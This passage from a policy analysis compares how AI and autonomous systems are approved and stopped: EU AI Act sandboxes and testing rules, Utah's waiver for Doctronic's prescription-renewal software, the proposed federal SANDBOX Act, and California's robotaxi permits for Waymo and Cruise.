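The eighth group is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Regulated products follow their own safety laws, many of which also require a notified body. If the medicines chatbot from the first section were a medical device that needed a notified body, that body could block its release by refusing a certificate.

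The provider of a biometric system can generally choose its notified body and must be able to appeal that body's decision. Approval certificates last up to four years for listed uses and up to five for regulated products, but the notified body can withdraw one earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whoever did the first one. This could matter a lot for products built on another company's model. If the frontier developer retires the model and the start-up has to switch to its successor, the ranking tool may change enough to need a new assessment, even though the start-up didn't want to change it.

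After release, the market surveillance authority can act alone within its own country. If it finds that the tool breaks the Act, it orders the start-up to fix, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the start-up fails to do so, the authority can provisionally ban the tool. The ban then counts as justified unless another member state's authority or the Commission objects within three months (30 days if the tool breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions). Under the rules for real-world tests, a lack of objection instead allows a project to start.

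### Testing without a sandbox

The start-up could test its tool on real candidates under Article 60 without joining a sandbox. It writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, both the test and the plan count as approved.

The exception is countries whose national law does not recognise tacit approval. There the test still needs an authorisation, so a start-up that has heard nothing after 30 days has to keep waiting. The same article can therefore have opposite results in two countries, and a provider needs to know each country's administrative law to tell whether it can start testing once the deadline passes.

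A test in several countries needs approval in each, but a refusal in one doesn't stop the test in the others. If five authorities decide independently and each approves with probability 0.9, the start-up has a 59% chance of being able to test in all five countries and is almost certain to be able to test in at least one.

Besides getting approval, the start-up must register the test in an EU database and have an establishment or a legal representative in the Union. It must sign an agreement with any employer that takes part, setting out who is responsible for what. People with suitable training must oversee the test. The test may run for six months, and the start-up can extend it by another six without a second approval if it notifies the authority and explains why.

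Candidates must give informed consent before the tool ranks them. They can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, so the employer would need another way to consider those who refuse. They can also demand that the start-up delete their data. (The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test does the person no harm.) It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so an employer couldn't let the tool reject people irrevocably. A consent form doesn't ensure that job applicants feel free to refuse an employer's request.

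While the test runs, the market surveillance authority can inspect it without warning. After a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think the start-up is breaking the conditions, it can suspend the test, end it or order changes. It must give reasons and explain how the start-up can challenge the decision. The start-up must report any serious incident and deal with the cause at once, and if it can't, it must suspend or end the test itself.

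The Omnibus extended Article 60, which used to cover only the listed uses, to products such as medical devices as well. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of products that have separate safety regimes, such as machinery and aircraft. It omits two of Article 60's conditions, the 30-day silence rule and the requirement that decisions be reversible. Silence alone cannot start one of these tests, because the provider and the authority have to agree a testing plan. Omitting the reversibility requirement makes sense because a machine's movement cannot be reversed after it has hit someone, but the omission removes a safeguard from the tests most likely to injure people.

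How much Article 60 restricts anyone today is debatable. It applies to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the section of the Act that defines them. Until December 2027, a start-up could argue that its ranking tool isn't yet legally high-risk and needs no permission for a trial.

### Would a provider want to join?

Participation is voluntary, so a sandbox can fail because no useful applicants come forward. Ahern expects three problems: authorities without enough capacity, poor coordination between countries, and terms that don't attract providers. She based this on the text of the Act and on what the 27 member states had made public by June 2025. Her forecast of how companies will behave can't yet be checked against their actual decisions.

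The complaint about capacity has some support. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* that national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, depending on the country. Their opinion is informed by their team's experience of offering assessment services to companies, but they have a stake in the answer because they are developing a tool to fill the gap they describe. If they are right, the 30-day rule is more worrying, because an authority with nobody able to evaluate a testing plan is the most likely to let the deadline pass. In many countries, the test would then go ahead without any official having understood it.

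The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that uneven resources could lead providers to choose the less stringent sandboxes, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. How much a provider would gain from this depends on how much weight a sandbox's exit report carries in other member states. A report that binds nobody gives providers little reason to seek a sandbox abroad. But Article 58 also calls for participation in any national sandbox to have the same legal effects across the Union, and the stronger those effects are, the more a provider gains by finding a lenient authority. Unless the Commission first makes the sandboxes similarly strict, making exit reports more valuable will also make arbitrage more tempting.

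The sources disagree about whether a sandbox can relax the rules. Ahern says it can't, and counts this among the deterrents. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, write that authorities may grant temporary derogations, for example from documentation or logging duties. Articles 57 and 58 contain no such general power, which supports Ahern's view, though the Act does offer some narrow relief besides the immunity from fines. Authorities can let a real-world test inside a sandbox run beyond Article 60's time limits, and can lift that article's specific condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, energy or transport, so the recruitment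 start-up wouldn't qualify.

Defenders of the sandboxes reply that providers mainly need to know what the law requires of them. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a place where authorities help businesses with new and complex legal questions before launch. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about rule relief, because a start-up that doesn't know whether its ranking tool meets the Act's requirements on bias may gain more from an official's reading of them than from a six-month exemption. The rise in fundraising after firms entered the FCA's sandbox suggests that investors also value a regulator's attention.

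Guidance from the authority running a sandbox only partly answers the complaint about the exit report, because providers want certainty that will last. Buscemi and colleagues describe the authority's role as interpretive guidance, with the exit report as supporting evidence in later audits. That is useful, but a harmonised standard gives more certainty. The standards are late, which the EU gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Sandboxes are therefore probably most attractive to providers before the standards arrive, but most countries don't have to open one until August 2027.

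Some member states have started before the August 2027 deadline. Spain created a pilot by royal decree in November 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. Pilots like this can show whether companies apply and what they find confusing, but not yet whether an exit report makes the Act's conformity assessment quicker, since no provider has to complete that assessment before December 2027. The first public figures are due in each authority's annual report a year after its sandbox opens, or August 2028 for a sandbox that opens at the deadline. Exit reports become public only if both the provider and the authority agree.

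### Models already on the market

The frontier model underneath the ranking tool goes through none of these steps. The Act allows a developer to release a general-purpose model in the EU without seeking any authority's approval. The developer must still document the model and, if it is among the most capable, evaluate and reduce serious risks.

The Commission's power comes afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has let it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before any formal request, the AI Office can run its own evaluations of the model and discuss remedies with the developer. If the developer refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

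This is a formal veto over a model that people are already using. The national authorities decide on one system for one purpose, usually in one country. The Commission's decision doesn't need the member states' consent, and it may affect thousands of products throughout the Union that use the model. If the Commission made the frontier developer withdraw its model, the start-up's ranking tool would stop working too, even if every authority that had examined the tool had no objection to it.

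The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar control over systems that developers build on their own models. The Office can investigate, order changes, and ban or recall a system. To enforce an order, it can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It has to notify the national authority before restricting a system in that country, but it doesn't need the authority's permission. The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

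For a frontier developer with its own chatbot, most of the EU's vetoes come after release. This lets products reach the public quickly, but it works poorly against harms that withdrawing the model cannot undo. An attacker who had used the model to steal data from a hospital's network, for example, would still have the data after a recall. If fear of a recall leads developers to consult the AI Office before release, the Office would have a de facto veto at that stage too.

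### The six-part count

The count follows the recruitment tool, with the medicines chatbot as the exception where a notified body has to approve the release.

| Part of the six-part count | Through a sandbox | Article 60 test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 2: national competent authority (admission), the same authority (sandbox plan) | 1 per country: market surveillance authority. Ethics review as well where the law requires it |
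| Approvals to widen or release | None for the recruitment tool, which its provider assesses. 1 for the medicines chatbot: notified body | The same |
| Who can stop it | Formal: national competent authority, data protection authority, market surveillance authority, model supplier under its contract, Commission (through the underlying model). De facto: employers that decline to take part | The same, except that the market surveillance authority replaces the competent authority as supervisor |
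| Deadline and silence rule | Admission: 3 months, once the implementing act applies; silence has no consequence | 30 days; silence means approval, except where national law rules out tacit approval |
| Appeal | None in the Act against refused admission; national law may provide one. Notified bodies must offer an appeal | The authority must explain how to challenge an objection or suspension |
| Outcome | Too early to measure: high-risk requirements begin in December 2027 | Too early to measure: wider testing rules began in August 2026 |

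## Utah's AI waivers and the prescription-renewal pilot

Utah can suspend a rule for one company's AI product, which the EU's sandboxes mostly can't do. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, inside the Department of Commerce, to negotiate these waivers. The best-known waiver lets software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renew prescriptions. Two officials signed it for the state. Six months later, most of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, and the same two officials refused within a day.

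### Getting a waiver

Utah law calls the waiver a "regulatory mitigation agreement". Any company that uses or wants to use AI in the state may apply under the Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*. The code's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements* include a plan to monitor and limit risks, consumer benefits that may outweigh those risks, and a test suitably limited in scale and length.

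The office can grant a waiver only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws for health workers. The office and the Division are both part of the Department of Commerce, so their approvals are probably less independent than they appear.

Under the Utah Code's *Program extension*, a waiver lasts at most 12 months. The company may request one 12-month extension, but must do so at least 30 days before the first term ends, and the office must decide before that term expires. The office may refuse for any lawful reason, according to the Utah Administrative Code's *Section R166-72-7*. The ordinary rules apply again after two years at most, so a permanent service would need a change in the law.

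Before Doctronic's waiver, Utah made agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

### Rules the state waived and rules it couldn't

The office, the Division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, though the published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The Division promised not to penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, which would otherwise count as practising without a licence. It also promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, and it relaxed some telehealth rules.

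State laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure stay in force, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must obtain any permit that another agency requires and obey federal law, which no state can waive. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe the drug. The pilot has a human as the named prescriber, which may be how it meets this requirement.

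The same Act gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over medical devices, which can include software. The FDA has taken no position on the pilot and declined to comment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might leave the matter to the states or eventually require authorisation. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, said the state had decided to "just take care of our side". Utah's waiver would be no defence if the FDA decided that the software was a device needing its authorisation, so the agency may hold a formal veto it has not used.

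Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The Division had to sign the waiver but cannot end the agreement at will. It can resume enforcement if Doctronic breaks the terms.

### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a private electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

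The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It can renew only the drugs on an agreed list of about 190, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The agreement reduces the physicians' part in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
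|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review reported the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stricter test. The agreement sets it at 250 patients across 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so the system could leave phase one with no reviewed cases for some drugs.

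A sample of 250 patients is too small to rule out a fairly common error, even for the list as a whole. Suppose each patient has one renewal, errors are independent, and physicians find no serious errors in phase one. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 250 cases. Finding none among all 1,250 patients would lower that limit to about 0.24%. In phase three, if one renewal in a thousand had a serious error, there would be about ten in 10,000 renewals, and the monthly samples would include at most one of them on average.

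It is also unclear who approves the move from one phase to the next. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it doesn't set a passing threshold or specify who judges the results. In April 2026 the state gave a stricter account, in which phase two depends on "consistent safety" in phase one, and phase three depends on safety in both. The office can enforce this by adding safeguards or cancelling the waiver. In practice, the pilot therefore needs approval before phase two and again before phase three, though the agreement doesn't state this.

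Doctronic must report to the office every month on the requests its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm the company knows of. It must also submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement ending. The physicians who review cases must have a Utah licence, but the agreement doesn't require them to be independent of the company.

### What the physicians found

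About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases in which physicians and the system disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had prioritized safety data.

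TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

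Out of 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven that a physician wasn't ready to renew. In phase one, a physician sees those cases before the pharmacy does. In phase two, the renewal would already have gone out by the time a physician saw it, and in phase three a physician would probably never look at most of them. These renewals may have been harmless, since a physician can want another test without finding the renewal dangerous. Physicians also disagree with one another, so the 91% figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which a second physician agrees with the first.

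Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent care appointments, in a study that the company's two founders co-authored. The pilot's lower figure is better evidence about renewals.

### A board with a voice

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the Division. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members (eight doctors and three physician assistants) signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It also objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients may spend years on outdated treatment without that judgement.

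Boyd and Mark Steinagel, director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, replied the next day in the Division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. Because a physician was still checking every renewal, they considered the pilot safe and would not suspend it. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that it had written the letter outside a public meeting, but invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

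The board could object to the pilot but had no veto, even in practice, since the state openly refused its request and the pilot continued. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its performance results with the "state medical board", but not to give it a vote. The state's reply answers the worry about immediate danger. The board's larger objection, to renewals that no physician has considered, applies mainly to the later phases. For those phases, the state's answer depends on the office's own judgement of whether the system has proved safe.

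Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, also supported suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which means somebody has to decide whether the drug caused it.

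Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, replied to such worries in January that the system runs more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The five-month figures can't support that claim because they measure agreement with physicians, not patient outcomes. The company has malpractice insurance that holds the system to a physician's standard.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget. She also warns that a company may change a tool substantially after its first approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement partly supports her second point, since it provides for Doctronic to keep improving the system during the pilot but doesn't require the 250-patient review to start again after an update. The version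 that eventually acts with little supervision could differ from the one the physicians checked.

On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to add a further safeguard by making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The pilot was still in phase one in late April, and physicians were still reviewing the system's recommendations at the time of the five-month results. The waiver's first term runs to late October 2026, and the pilot needs an extension to continue after that. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

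### The SANDBOX Act and silence as consent

In Utah, a pilot can't start if a party fails to respond, because the waiver takes effect only when every party has signed. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a different rule for federal waivers in September 2025. Under his SANDBOX Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The director would have 14 days to send the application to each agency whose rules the company wanted waived. Each agency would then have 90 days to decide and could request one 30-day extension.

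If an agency missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection and could proceed. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who would have 60 days to uphold or overrule the refusal. If every agency agreed, the director would have to grant the waiver.

A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was violating the waiver's terms and could not correct the violation. The bill covers federal agencies' rules and guidance but not state law, so Doctronic would still have needed Utah's waiver.

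The law firm Steptoe, in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, describes the silence rule as a presumption that the agency has no objection. Public Citizen slightly overstates the rule by describing it as granting waivers automatically. No waiver would take effect until the company had a written agreement with both the director and the head of the agency, so an agency that had missed its deadline might still be able to hold up the waiver.

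The bill's supporters want a predictable process for companies. Arm, the chip designer, argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* that a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. A silence rule serves that aim because an agency could not block an application by ignoring it. Cruz also says the bill has safeguards against fraud and risks to health and safety.

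But those safeguards depend heavily on the agency's answer. The written agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks that the agency identified in its decision, and the company must warn consumers about the same risks. If the agency never replied, it would have identified no risks for the agreement or the warnings to cover. Not replying would also be the least work for an overstretched agency, because a refusal has to explain how likely each risk is and why a partial approval wouldn't work.

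Suppose an agency receives 100 applications, has the staff to examine 50, and refuses 20 of those. If silence counts as approval, as it usually does under the EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests, 80 applications pass, compared with 30 if silence counts as refusal, even though the agency's judgement of the products is the same. The 50 it doesn't reach may well include the most technical applications, which take longest to examine and most need scrutiny.

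Opposition has continued since the bill's introduction. Dozens of public interest groups signed the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*, and in September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's legislative tracker, *SANDBOX Act* (2025), showed no action since the day Cruz introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs.

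### The six-part count

| Part of the six-part count | Utah's Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|
| Approvals to start | 2: Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Division of Professional Licensing |
| Approvals to widen or release | 2 in practice: Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (phase two), the same office (phase three). Permanent use would need a change in the law |
| Who can stop it | Formal: Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy; Division of Professional Licensing if Doctronic breaks the terms; possibly the FDA. De facto: none known |
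| Deadline and silence rule | Start: no effect until all parties sign. Extension: decision due before the 12 months end; without one, the waiver lapses |
| Appeal | None in the agreement against termination; disputes under it go to a Utah court |
| Outcome | Launched around the start of 2026; still in phase one in late April; physicians still reviewing recommendations in the five-month results |

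## California's robotaxi permits: two regulators and a city without a veto

California has already taken robotaxis through stages that Utah's prescription pilot has yet to reach, from a supervised test to a paid service open to the public. The outcomes are known, though software that drives a taxi isn't frontier AI because it does a single job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in much of the state. Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its driverless permits 75 days after winning its biggest approval, and its robotaxi service never resumed.

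### Five approvals from two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it, but only after the DMV has approved.

The California DMV issues three permits. The first allows testing with a safety driver ready to take over behind the wheel, the second allows testing without one, and the third, the deployment permit, opens the cars to the public. Rules adopted in April 2026 require companies to get the permits in order and to drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. The deployment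 permit covers only the places and conditions in which the company has designed the cars to drive, called the "operational design domain".

A test phase of 50,000 miles can reveal that a car keeps stopping in the road, but it is too short to measure how often the car crashes. American police record roughly six million crashes a year over about three trillion miles of driving, or one per half a million miles. A car that crashed at that rate would have about a 10% chance of a crash during one phase, and a car twice as dangerous would have about an 18% chance. A phase without a crash therefore hardly distinguishes the two, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

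The company needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, the kind that limousine firms hold, and then an authorisation to charge fares for driverless rides. The authorisation requires a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders get help and what happens if somebody hostile approaches the car. These two bring the number of approvals to five. The CPUC also has permits for free rides with a safety driver, free rides without one, and paid rides with one. Its rules don't prescribe a set progression through these, but Waymo and Cruise each obtained all three, for a total of eight approvals each.

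Expanding the service area requires two more approvals. The DMV must amend the deployment permit, and CPUC staff must then approve a revised passenger safety plan. According to the dates in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff took six weeks to review Waymo's plan in 2024, nearly eight weeks in 2025, and six and a half months in 2026. During the 2026 review, they asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety when the service breaks down.

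Few companies reach deployment. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six have received permits to test without one. Only Waymo still has a deployment permit. These figures don't separate companies that the DMV turned down from those that ran out of money or are still testing.

### Small steps and large ones

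Waymo was the first of the two to test without a driver and the second to charge for driverless rides.

| Permission | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing without a driver | By November 2018 | October 2020 |
| CPUC: free driverless rides | November 2022 | June 2021 |
| DMV: driverless deployment | By December 2022 | September 2021 |
| CPUC: paid rides with a safety driver | February 2022 | February 2022 |
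| CPUC: paid driverless rides | August 2023 | June 2022 (limited), August 2023 (all hours, citywide) |

*Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018) reported the first of these permits, which Automotive Fleet describes as limited to parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns. Cruise overtook Waymo by starting with a much smaller paid service. The CPUC let Cruise run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. Waymo waited, then applied to operate throughout the city at all hours, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph.

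Cruise took smaller steps than the other company, but Cruise failed. Two companies are too few to prove anything about step size, but Cruise's history shows that a cautious first stage offers little protection if regulators don't consider what happened in it when they decide on the next approval.

### The vote of August 2023

By the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise could already offer free driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). The CPUC was deciding whether they could charge fares. San Francisco's transport agencies wanted the CPUC to limit the whole service, since a company that earns money from each ride has a reason to add cars.

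The city's transport agency, SFMTA, argued in its protest against Waymo's application that nobody had anticipated the street obstructions reported to 911 after Cruise's limited paid service began. The city asked the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, to let the fleet grow only by set amounts, and to publish performance data for 30 days before each expansion. Its county transportation authority, SFCTA (2023), wrote that by 7 August driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times, sometimes by driving over fire hoses. The city conceded that most of the traffic blockages it had documented did not involve Waymo, but it couldn't tell whether that was because Waymo's cars drove better or because they had driven less.

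CPUC staff ruled that the city had not made a valid protest, because it was objecting to policy and reopening questions that the CPUC had settled in 2020. The CPUC still answered the city's arguments in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). It would not cap the fleet or shrink the area that the DMV had approved, because the DMV has authority over driving safety. The CPUC shared the city's concern about blocked streets and emergency scenes, but called the reports of these incidents "anecdotes" and said they were not robust enough to change its conclusions.

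The CPUC also admitted that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to spot new safety problems. The rules set no minimum standard for a company's past performance. San Francisco therefore had to supply rigorous evidence to influence the decision, even though the state had not required anyone to collect that evidence and the decision did not depend on it.

In the CPUC's defence, it was applying published rules to a company that had met them, and it is hard for companies to plan when a regulator adds conditions halfway through an application. The CPUC promised to improve the rules separately, and new data requirements followed in November 2024, 15 months after the vote.

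The commissioners approved both companies by three votes to one after six and a half hours of public comment (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). Within a week, San Francisco (2023) asked the CPUC to put Waymo's approval on hold, and it later sought a rehearing. Waymo's approval has withstood legal challenge, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

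### What a city can stop

San Diego's transit agency got the same answer in 2026 when it complained that stalled robotaxis could block its trolleys and argued that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. CPUC staff replied that driving safety was a matter for the DMV and that local control was a question for a future rule change. Waymo launched in San Diego at the start of September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I feel safer around a Waymo* (2026).

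Waymo argues that a local veto would create a patchwork of rules. This argument has some force, because if a service area covered ten cities and each approved independently with probability 0.9, all ten would approve only 35% of the time. But San Francisco had asked the CPUC for limits on hours, area and fleet size, which the state could have set without giving any city a veto.

Cities can still veto some smaller matters. Robotaxis need an airport's consent to pick up passengers there. The CPUC kept this condition when it opened airports to all its robotaxi programmes in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Although San Francisco can't keep Waymo off its streets, it can refuse to let Waymo pick up passengers at its international airport, which the city owns.

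The California DMV's new rules also let local emergency officials message companies to close an area to driverless cars during an incident. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message. Since July 2026, police who see a robotaxi break a traffic law have been able to send the company a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). From July 2028, a company may also be fined if its car obstructs emergency services for more than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). These rules address several of San Francisco's 2023 complaints, but none lets a city keep robotaxis out.

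### One collision and two permits

A week after the August vote, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed. The city had just tried and failed to get limits on fleet size from the CPUC.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

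Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw in the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on the video to show officials what happened in their meetings, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff had not described the dragging to the DMV.

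The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the CPUC's rules, a DMV suspension automatically suspends the company's authorisation to charge fares, so one agency's decision ended the service. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later.

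In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. The next month its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition. That decision permanently closed a service that the DMV had already halted.

### Did the approvals matter?

Cruise's limited night service revealed a problem, as an early stage should. Its thirty cars, running on quiet streets, stopped in bad places and got in the way of firefighters. But the CPUC then judged the applications for the next stage on whether they were complete and the passenger plans reasonable. The results of Cruise's first paid stage did not keep it out of the next one, whereas a poor result in phase II usually keeps a drug out of phase III.

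When they approved the permits, the regulators also missed the fault that injured the woman. More test miles probably would not have exposed it, because another vehicle very rarely throws a pedestrian in front of a car. A reviewer who asked what the software does in the seconds after a collision might have found the fault in a simulation. This is a reason to value a demanding safety case more than a higher mileage requirement.

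In Cruise's case, the power to suspend mattered more than all the approvals before it. Cruise passed every stage required for a paid driverless service, and the DMV ended that service with one decision 22 days after the collision. The DMV could do this because Cruise needed a state permit to operate. Texas, where Cruise also ran robotaxis, required no state permit at the time, and Cruise stopped its cars there voluntarily.

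Suspension also came only after someone had been badly hurt. This is easier to accept for robotaxis than for frontier models, because the damage from a robotaxi is limited to one street and the company can take its whole fleet off the road the same day.

### Waymo's freeways

Waymo has grown substantially since the vote. By the company's count, it was giving over a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County by late 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Infobae puts its fleet at about 4,000 cars, roughly 1,200 of them in the Bay Area.

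Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) repeats these figures. Such comparisons depend on which human drivers and roads the company chooses as its benchmark. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because Waymo had more cars there.

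A good average can hide repeated failures in an uncommon situation. Waymo opened California's freeways to passengers in November 2025, paused the service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and restarted it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Between the pause and the restart, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the fault. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

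Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV acted anyway, six days after the first November incident, whereas it had suspended Cruise's permits only after an injury. Road workers may have escaped injury by luck, and waiting for a crash to find out would have put them at risk.

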